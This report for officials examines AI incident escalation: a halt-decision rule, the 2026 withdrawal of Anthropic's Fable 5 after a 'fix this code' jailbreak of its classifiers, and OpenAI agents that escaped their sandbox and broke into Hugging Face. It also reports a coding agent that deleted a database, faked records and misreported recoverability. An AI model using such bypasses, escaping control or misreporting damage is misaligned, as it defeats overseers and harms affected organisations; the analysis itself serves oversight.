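Officials already use scales like this for terrorism and military readiness. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. She adds that policymakers need to ask for the critical information, without having to master the technical details.

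The levels are better suited to describing the general state of AI than to judging one event. The visa incident started in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it ended on a live government website, which suggests level 2 or higher. Several indicators are also interpretations rather than observations. An agent that files a form on the wrong website may be pursuing the wrong goal or may have mistaken one site for another, and the logs could look much the same in both cases. An official should therefore ask what the agent did before considering which indicator it matches.

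Tkeshelashvili and colleagues themselves warn that control could fail in ways nobody has foreseen, that a system may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI may move faster than people can respond. These are good reasons to seek expert advice well before level 4.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of escalation criteria on ten documented incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents needed international coordination, two warranted an alert and three needed no international response. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear. A case of misaligned behaviour by an autonomous agent warranted only an alert, so even criteria designed for AI may not classify a control incident as an emergency.

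Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of event immediately, without waiting for proof of harm: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; someone or something copying model weights out of the company; and the developer losing control of a model. They argue that early escalation is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe, irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. For example, a developer may see that its model advised someone on making a toxin but not what that person did next. A hospital may see the poisoned patients without knowing that an AI model was involved, so only an official who hears from both can connect the advice to the poisonings.

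They also propose assessing incidents with the same root cause together. Twenty stray visa forms and one false police tip look minor separately, but an official would want to know if the same fault in a company's test environment had produced both.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the handling of a catastrophic incident into detection, verification, response and recovery. It mainly covers the last two, so it offers little help with establishing what is happening. But it distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control, and an adviser should raise this distinction early. In an accidental case, such as a runaway interaction between trading agents, automatic cut-offs like those on stock exchanges can act before any official hears about it. In an adversarial case, an AI system is working against the people trying to stop it, and officials must authorise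 increasingly severe measures.

Gruetzemacher thinks officials need extremely confident verification before taking the most severe measures, such as shutting down critical infrastructure, but concedes that they may not be able to get it quickly. They could therefore have to decide whether to take those measures while the evidence is still weak. If nobody yet knows whether an incident is accidental or adversarial, advisers should tell officials so plainly.

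### Eight questions for the first briefing

These proposals, and the division of knowledge between companies and government, suggest eight questions. No single organisation can answer all of them.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| What happened, and who saw it? | The lab, from its logs; affected organisations, for what reached their systems |
| Can anyone reproduce it? | A testing institute such as CAISSI or UK AISI, with the lab's help |
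| Is it continuing? | The lab, for its own machines; affected organisations and intelligence services, for activity elsewhere |
| Can other public models do the same? | A testing institute or outside experts |
| Who is exposed? | The lab, for its customers; CISA, for infrastructure; intelligence services, for possible foreign exploitation |
| What would each available action cost? | The lab and its customers, with outside experts to check their figures |
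| Are the harm and the action reversible? | The lab and affected organisations for the harm; the agency taking the action for its own measures |
| What evidence would change the assessment? | Whoever made the assessment, with an outside expert to challenge it |

The first answer officials get should separate what someone saw from what they concluded. For example, "the agent tried to evade its limits" is a conclusion that may not follow from the observation that "the agent submitted 20 forms." Officials also need to know whether any of the account came from the AI itself. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the operator that the data couldn't be restored, which delayed recovery. An official who asked whether the damage was reversible would have been badly misinformed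 if someone had passed on the agent's answer.

Officials need to know how often testers can reproduce the behavior, and whether they used the same model, tools and instructions as in the original event. An agent that misbehaves in three runs out of 50 is a different problem from one that misbehaves every time. A lab that says it has stopped the agent may have stopped only the copy it knows about.

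Officials need to know whether other public models can give the same dangerous help as the jailbroken one. If people can easily get that help from several competitors, withdrawing the model removes little of the danger. The comparison should include open-weight models, which anyone can download and no company can recall. Officials lacked answers to some of these questions in June 2026, when they ordered Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model.

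To judge whether an incident is reversible, Gomez and colleagues ask in turn whether people can contain the event, regain control of the system, restore it to its earlier technical state, and return society to how it was before. Anthropic could stop the agent that filed the visa forms, and the State Department could ignore the forms. A company whose weights have spread to unknown computers may never be able to contain them. The government's own action needs the same scrutiny. A six-hour pause is easy to lift, though the customers it interrupted may have lost work. A public warning that a model is dangerous is very hard to take back.

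To answer the last question, an adviser has to commit to something that can be checked. The adviser might say, "If testers cannot reproduce the behaviour in 100 attempts by six o'clock, I will think this was probably a fault in the test setup." The official then knows when to revisit the decision and what to look for.

Someone has to be able to answer these questions at short notice. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that improvising the entire response to an AI crisis would probably take too long, and that governments need channels connecting technical experts to policymakers. Participants in European crisis exercises also wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance, according to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

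### A rule for deciding whether to halt

Officials can use the answers in a simple rule: halt if p × L > C, where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss a halt would prevent if the danger is real, and C is the cost of halting. L and C must be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. L should exclude harm that would happen anyway, for instance because an attacker could switch to another model.

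Dividing both sides by L gives the lowest probability at which a halt is worthwhile, C/L. Weather forecasters have used this ratio for decades. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI forecasting system, puts typical values for severe weather at around 0.01 to 0.2, so a 1% chance of disaster can sometimes justify precautions. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) applies the same rule to bridges. It includes the costs of rebuilding, deaths, longer journeys and lost time, and updates the probability of failure as new measurements arrive.

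Gruetzemacher takes a similar position on AI, proposing that the threshold for a containment measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would do. The rule also takes into account the probability that the danger is real, which people usually disagree about in the first hours.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p = 2%, L = 1,000 and C = 50. The expected loss from letting the model run is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is less than 50, so officials following the rule would wait. A halt would be worthwhile only if p were above 5%.

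Now suppose that testers can quickly try to reproduce the behaviour, and that their test gives the right answer 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real. Imagine 1,000 alarms like this one:

- The danger is real in 20 of them. The test is positive for 18 and misses 2.
- The danger is not real in the other 980. The test is wrongly positive for 98 and correctly negative for 882.

Of the 116 positive results, 18 come from real cases, so a positive result raises p to about 15.5% and the expected loss to 155, well above the cost of halting. Of the 884 negative results, 2 come from real cases, so a negative result lowers p to about 0.2% and the expected loss to about 2. A short delay for testing can therefore settle whether to halt.

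The test also cuts the average loss by more than half, assuming that the delay itself does no harm. Without the test, the best policy is never to halt, and the average loss is 20 per alarm. With it, the official orders 116 halts and fails to prevent 2 disasters, and the average loss is 7.8 per alarm.

Even after a positive test, most halts will turn out to have been unnecessary (98 of 116 in this example). An official who follows the rule will often have to explain why they stopped a harmless model. Judging the decision by its outcome in one case would be unfair, and it would teach the next official to wait too long.

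### When the rule fails

The calculation changes if harm occurs while people wait for the test. With the numbers above, testing first is still the best choice unless more than about two-thirds of the avoidable loss would occur during the delay. If p starts at 10%, however, the case for halting is strong even before the test, and testing first is better only if less than about a third of the avoidable loss would occur during the delay. Pausing the model during the test may be better than either option. If the pause cost 5, it would be worth doing at p = 10% once the delay put more than about 6% of the loss at risk.

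A poor test can also waste time. Because agents behave differently from one run to the next, testers might reproduce a real danger only half the time. If p starts at 10% and the test still gives false alarms 10% of the time, a negative result lowers p only to about 5.8%. This is above the 5% threshold, so the official should halt whatever the result and need not wait for it. Officials can ask any adviser who recommends more testing which result would change the decision.

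Sometimes nobody can estimate the loss. If L could be anything from 1,000 to 100,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 5% to 0.05%, and even a good estimate of p may not be enough to decide. One alternative is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. This requires no probabilities, but it could mean halting at every alarm, however unlikely the threat. It also gives little guidance when a halt could itself be disastrous, for instance if hospitals depend on the model. Reversibility is probably a better guide in these cases. An official who cannot estimate L can still prefer a pause of a few hours to either a permanent withdrawal or doing nothing.

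The rule also relies on estimates from people who may be biased. The developer would bear much of the cost of a halt but suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, so it has reason to give a low p and a high C. If a company would say "there is no danger" in 95% of harmless cases and 80% of dangerous ones, an official who put the chance of danger at 2% should lower it only to about 1.7% after hearing this. Competitors may be biased the other way because they could gain from a halt, and a researcher who has predicted this kind of event for years may be too quick to conclude that it has happened. An official can reduce these biases by asking for logs instead of conclusions and by having someone other than the developer run the test.

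The model's test results may also be misleading. If the model behaves differently when it is being tested, a negative result is weaker evidence than the 90% figure suggests, and repeating the test under the same conditions will not help much. Even an honest and accurate estimate can be misunderstood as it is passed to the decision-maker, because people understand words such as "unlikely" to mean very different probabilities.

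## The June 2026 order to withdraw Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the order was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

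Officials acted about a day after hearing that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides mostly agree on what the model did but disagree about whether it was dangerous.

### The two models and the earlier disputes

Mythos-class models are unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic introduced the first one in April and gave access only to selected companies and security teams, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safety classifiers that block hacking requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It gave Glasswing members access to Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted.

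The public release therefore depended heavily on the classifiers. Anthropic reported at launch that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. It also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards one during brief testing, and that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. An official who had read the announcement closely would have expected someone to find at least a narrow jailbreak soon.

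It is unclear whether the government approved the launch. Anthropic says it received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company was more cautious in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, saying that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. Review was voluntary under the executive order signed a week before, so the lack of an objection is weak evidence of approval.

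Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The two sides then had a dispute over Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked.

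The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak may have prompted the order but been only part of the reason for it. Gizmodo advises some caution about the report because the Post relied on anonymous sources and belongs to Jeff Bezos, the executive chairman of Amazon, and Amazon researchers found the jailbreak.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

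Amazon's researchers had been testing Fable 5 and had told Anthropic about their finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources.

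Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, reports that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so an unprompted warning would have gone against its financial interest. A reply to officials who were already looking for problems would deserve less weight.

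At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the five had also found a workaround, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The public accounts don't make clear whether officials heard about five independent discoveries, which would have been much stronger evidence, or heard five companies pass on Amazon's news.

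Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, called a meeting of top White House officials, according to The Decoder. Digital Today, summarising Politico, reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, attended an emergency meeting with him. The administration tried to contact Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who took the call after about an hour and a quarter. Three more calls followed. Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took part in the talks. Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, and Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

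According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The Decoder reports that the 90-minute deadline came with the written order, more than four hours later. The earlier time is more likely, because Axios spoke to the source directly and Herrera and Nolan also put the ultimatum before the order. In that case, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. and officials waited almost three more hours before using their legal powers, which gives some support to their claim that the order was a last resort.

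The officials' account seems to overstate how long they spent trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which also draws on Politico, puts it at about 24 hours. But Reuters dates the administration's first contact with the company to Friday, as do Herrera and Nolan, so even a call just after midnight would have left less than 18 hours before the order. The longer figure probably includes the time officials spent talking to Amazon and to one another.

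Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). President Trump had approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Nearly everything public about the calls comes from unnamed people on either side, and both sides had reason to slant their accounts. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and officials had to justify an unprecedented order. The most reliable points are therefore those on which both sides agree: officials demanded a withdrawal before they issued the order, Amodei told them the finding was minor, and he did not take the models down until the order came. The case shows that a private warning can lead to a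 worldwide shutdown in little more than a day, but it is a poor guide to how officials would treat a company they had no quarrel with.

### The legal order

Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export, so the requirement also covered many of Anthropic's own staff.

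Press reports disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026), a Reuters story, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Both reports can be right if he named a type of risk without giving facts about these models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details.

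Export-control experts told Reuters that the department might lack the authority to issue the order, because people use these models remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. Lawfare, however, found the likely legal framework at least "facially plausible".

Even if the order was lawful, an export control is an odd remedy for a jailbreak. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5, provided Anthropic could check users' nationalities. It also covered Mythos 5, which was restricted to vetted organisations and had no comparable cyber safeguards to bypass. Amazon's discovery gave officials little reason to include Mythos 5, but their earlier worries about Glasswing's foreign members did give them one.

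### What Amazon's researchers found

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the cybersecurity company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the experiment in roughly these steps:

1. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws, and wrote new code in which they deliberately planted others.
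2. They gave this code to three models (Fable 5, Mythos and Opus) with the instruction "review the code for security issues", which Fable 5 declined to follow.
3. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 complied.
4. Through several further steps, partly by hand, they turned the output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. If the model adds a check that rejects passwords longer than 64 characters, a reader learns that a longer password probably did something harmful. The test scripts can also demonstrate an attack, because they often have to attempt it to check that the repair stops it.

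Anthropic later acknowledged part of this. On 12 June it wrote that the technique had identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first public account had omitted this, though security officials would have wanted to know it.

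The word "jailbreak" can also mislead because it covers bypasses of very different severity. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer one of these requests. A narrow but harmful one gets it to do a specific dangerous thing, such as writing one kind of attack code. With a universal jailbreak, the same technique would also help an attacker break into a network, move between its machines and steal data. Anthropic classified Amazon's finding as minor.

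Officials seem to have heard something more alarming. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) quotes one as saying that another company had claimed to jailbreak "Mythos". This isn't exactly false, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but it suggests that anyone could now use the hacking abilities Anthropic had withheld from the public. Amazon's experiment, as Moussouris describes it, did not establish that.

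### Whether known flaws are evidence of danger

Finding known flaws is weak evidence of unusual ability, because the flaws and their published fixes may have been in the model's training data. The researchers had also chosen the code, whereas a real attacker must first work out where to look. Planted flaws are likely to be familiar types, because someone had to think of them.

Anthropic's strongest evidence is its comparison with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Kimi is openly available, so no US order could withdraw it.

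However, Amazon's experiment tested the safeguard as well as the model's ability, and known flaws are reasonable material for that because researchers can check the answers without exposing live software to attack. Anthropic's comparison leaves open the important question of whether "fix this code" would also have worked on difficult code, where a Mythos-class model can do things other models cannot. A test that every model passes is too easy to show how much of the strongest model's ability the bypass made available.

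A harder test could show whether the bypass exposed abilities unique to Mythos 5. For example, testers could assemble 50 difficult flaws, of which Mythos 5 found 40 and Opus 4.8 found 10 (invented numbers), and then give Fable 5 the same code with the words "fix this code". If Fable 5 found about 40, the safeguard would have failed to block Mythos 5's additional abilities, and if it found about 10, the bypass would have added little to what Opus 4.8 could already do. None of the public accounts describes such a test. However, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

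After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for jailbreak severity. Reasonable people could rate the Amazon finding differently under the scale's four proposed criteria.

| Criterion | How the Amazon finding might score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Low on the published evidence, since weaker models produced the same results |
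| Breadth: how many offensive tasks or targets it works for | Unclear; it opened one kind of task, but a user could try the same words on any code |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little effort an attack then needs | Middling; the prompt was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability: how easily someone can obtain the technique | High; a programmer could type it by accident |

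Capability gain probably deserves the most weight, since a halt prevents little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere.

### The officials' case and Anthropic's case

The officials' best argument starts from Anthropic's warnings. For two months the company had said that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for general release. It then released the same underlying model worldwide, protected by classifiers, and one of its largest investors found a way past them within two days. CyberScoop reported that officials concluded that if researchers in the United States could do this, foreign adversaries could too. One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government's systems were better protected, perhaps for a few weeks. That delay might well be worthwhile if the alternative was a serious attack on banks or government networks.

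David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had first asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking described Anthropic's initial position to Axios as "we're not going to do anything". A source close to the company denies that it ever refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier to block the technique, so the problem was at least partly fixable.

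Officials may have had another reason for the order. Nolan recounts a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the US government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Good intelligence that the group had used the jailbreak would greatly strengthen the case for the order, but officials might have been unable to share it with people who lacked security clearances. Outsiders cannot check whether officials had such intelligence or whether they were unable to share it.

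Anthropic's best argument is that the government acted on a technical claim without putting it in writing or testing it against the obvious alternatives. The company says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, even though it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and others. It thinks nearly all new releases would stop if every company had to withdraw models over such findings. The order cut off Fable 5, which Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to. It also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that NSA was one of them.

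The complaint about verbal evidence needs qualifying, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and by Friday night Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. But it did not have the government's reasoning, so it could respond to Amazon's finding but not to anything officials had added from other sources.

The two sides were arguing about different parts of the rule for deciding whether to halt. Officials pointed out that the safeguard had a hole, which affects the probability of misuse. Anthropic replied that other models offered the same help, which affects how much loss a halt would prevent. Both claims could have been true. The missing fact was how much more harm someone could do with Fable 5 and the bypass than with a model that would stay available anyway.

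### Whether NSA or the Commerce testing centre examined the finding first

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, has denied that the order rested on Jassy's warning. S&P Global quotes him as saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI, the centre that tests AI models.

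Kessler did not answer the main question, which is whether CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before 5:21 p.m. on Friday. He only described which office assesses models in general. CAISI already had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release, so its staff were in a good position to help, but none of the public accounts of the calls on 11 and 12 June mentions them.

The evidence about NSA is even thinner. According to flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*, the administration says that Amazon's findings were shown to the agency and that it had "proof", which it has not described. The blog's author opposed the order and is a friend of Moussouris, so he had little reason to invent a point in the government's favour. Still, an NSA analyst could have read the report and found it worrying without running any tests.

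NSA may therefore have seen the finding, but there is no public evidence that either body reproduced it or tried it on other models before the order. Once testers had Amazon's code and prompts, they could probably have run them on GPT-5.5 the same afternoon. This would have tested Anthropic's central claim, though not whether the bypass also worked on harder code. If CAISI did run this test and senior officials overruled it, nobody has disclosed that.

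### The outside experts

Moussouris was well qualified to review the report. She sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, served on the government's Cyber Safety Review Board and helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, to protect defensive security work. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In her view, Fable 5 had done what defenders need by finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse for defence.

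Her review had little effect on the administration. Officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. She had also entered the dispute at Anthropic's request, and few others could check her reading because Amazon's report was not public.

On Sunday 14 June, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. SC Media reported that the letter soon had 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former security chiefs and a former chief responsible AI officer of the NSA. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak had enabled only secure code review. They asked for restrictions based on scientific evidence and a transparent process.

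The letter is good evidence of what experienced practitioners thought such models could do, but weaker evidence about Amazon's finding because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her colleagues had not read the report. The argument also has a gap, because if Mythos-class models are not uniquely good, losing them for a few weeks should not hurt defenders much. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other and noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

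Officials were meanwhile insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. If they did, no company could have met the demand. Sacks wrote that weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved", but many AI security experts say that every current model is vulnerable to some jailbreak and that no technical fix exists. One reason is that a developer repairing a website and a criminal planning to attack it can send exactly the same request, so a classifier strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop many developers.

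### How the models returned

Three of Anthropic's senior technical staff, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, were due at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and Cairncross joined the meeting. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Nextgov put the number of approved organisations at around 100. Fable 5 stayed offline. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using it. They could limit Mythos 5 to approved users, but for Fable 5 they had to rely on the classifiers.

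Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company's post gives the classifier's block rate as "over 99%", and Nextgov also reports more than 99%. Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, but this report uses Anthropic's figure because the company is the original source.

Blocking 99.9% of attempts would let through a tenth as many as blocking 99%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic may notice a user who keeps trying. The figure also covers only this technique, not jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

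According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate and the original safeguards were already that strong, the case for an emergency order looks weaker, unless officials had reasons beyond the jailbreak.

The new classifier also interrupts more ordinary programming work. Moussouris was wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, but she correctly predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. After the model returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails". The security benefit may be small, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws and demonstrate the same attack. The change therefore protects the public mainly if the bypass could have drawn out more powerful capabilities than Amazon showed.

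On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in his letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. None of the published conditions requires safeguards that are impossible to bypass.

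Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, and to have staff monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Officials should then hear about the next serious jailbreak from Anthropic, with technical staff available to explain it, before another company's chief executive brings it up on a call about something else. They would still depend on Anthropic to decide which jailbreaks are significant.

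It is hard to tell which change persuaded the government. Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about foreign nationals. The new classifier may have persuaded officials, or they may have finished protecting their own systems, which one official had said they needed to do. They may also have mainly wanted Anthropic to take them more seriously. A source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios in mid-June that a change of attitude might be enough if perfect safeguards proved impossible.

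OpenAI did not wait for an explanation of the Anthropic order. In late June, it limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request, although the executive order had set up only a voluntary review. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be justified, called for "clear rules and consistent standards", CyberScoop reported. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the Anthropic order could discourage AI labs from being open with officials about their models.

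## When AI agents acted without instruction in 2026 and governments were told

In June, news of a possible jailbreak reached the White House two days after Fable 5's release. A month later, OpenAI's models broke into another company, and for more than a week no one, including OpenAI, knew whose models they were. Several similar cases became public over the following three months. Their dates allow a rough account of who learned what, when, and from whom.

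### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on Thursday 16 July 2026, after detecting it earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system ran from start to finish. The company did not know which model powered the agents or who was behind them. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, specifically local police according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

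The police therefore had a report of a serious break-in but no suspect. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that many of the experts Bailey consulted assumed a foreign government was probing American defences. That was a reasonable guess, because the attack was large, automated and unusually skilful, but an official who acted on it would have asked the intelligence agencies to look abroad while the agents were still running on an American company's test machines.

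OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity in the company's research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had left on an outside service, and they called Hugging Face again. It had already replaced two of those keys after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server, though it is unclear whether anyone there understood what it meant. The two companies identified the source by sharing what they had found, apparently without help from any government agency.

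OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July, a day after discovering it, though no law required it to. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that the version the governor signed did not.

The announcement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. On the same day, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face and contacted the company to disclose it. OpenAI gave a fuller account in a technical report, which Casar (2026), a member of Congress, dates to 26 August. It explained that the alert of 19 July concerned its own systems and that nothing at the time linked the alert to Hugging Face. Bailey had asked in late July which company had alerted the other,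 and each turned out to have held part of the answer.

The technical report also disclosed warnings that OpenAI's staff had received before the breach:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages in a way nobody had intended and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test of hacking skills. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
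- On 5 July, a second alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' messages to one another were.
- On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software behind that service, about a flaw in it. Hacking tests resumed the next day, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

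The breach of Hugging Face's main systems took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff had noticed something wrong on three occasions, but they either judged the signs tolerable or did not get the point across to those in charge. OpenAI could hardly have told officials about the problem before its own leaders understood it. JFrog is the first outsider known to have heard anything, and it is unclear whether OpenAI told it that AI agents had found the flaw.

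OpenAI also kept disclosing new details after the announcement. On 28 July it said that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident and a few more accounts in other tests, and that it had deactivated the research model mainly responsible. The next day, staff found another version from the same model family and shut it down. If an official had asked OpenAI on 21 July who was exposed and whether the activity had stopped, the company would probably have answered both questions honestly but incorrectly.

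### What the US government did in July

A White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation. The Reuters report of this statement, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), does not specify who briefed him or when. The briefing may have come from OpenAI before the announcement, or from a White House aide who had read about it.

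Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said he had spoken to OpenAI employees after the announcement. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), so it is unclear whether Hugging Face's police report had reached federal investigators.

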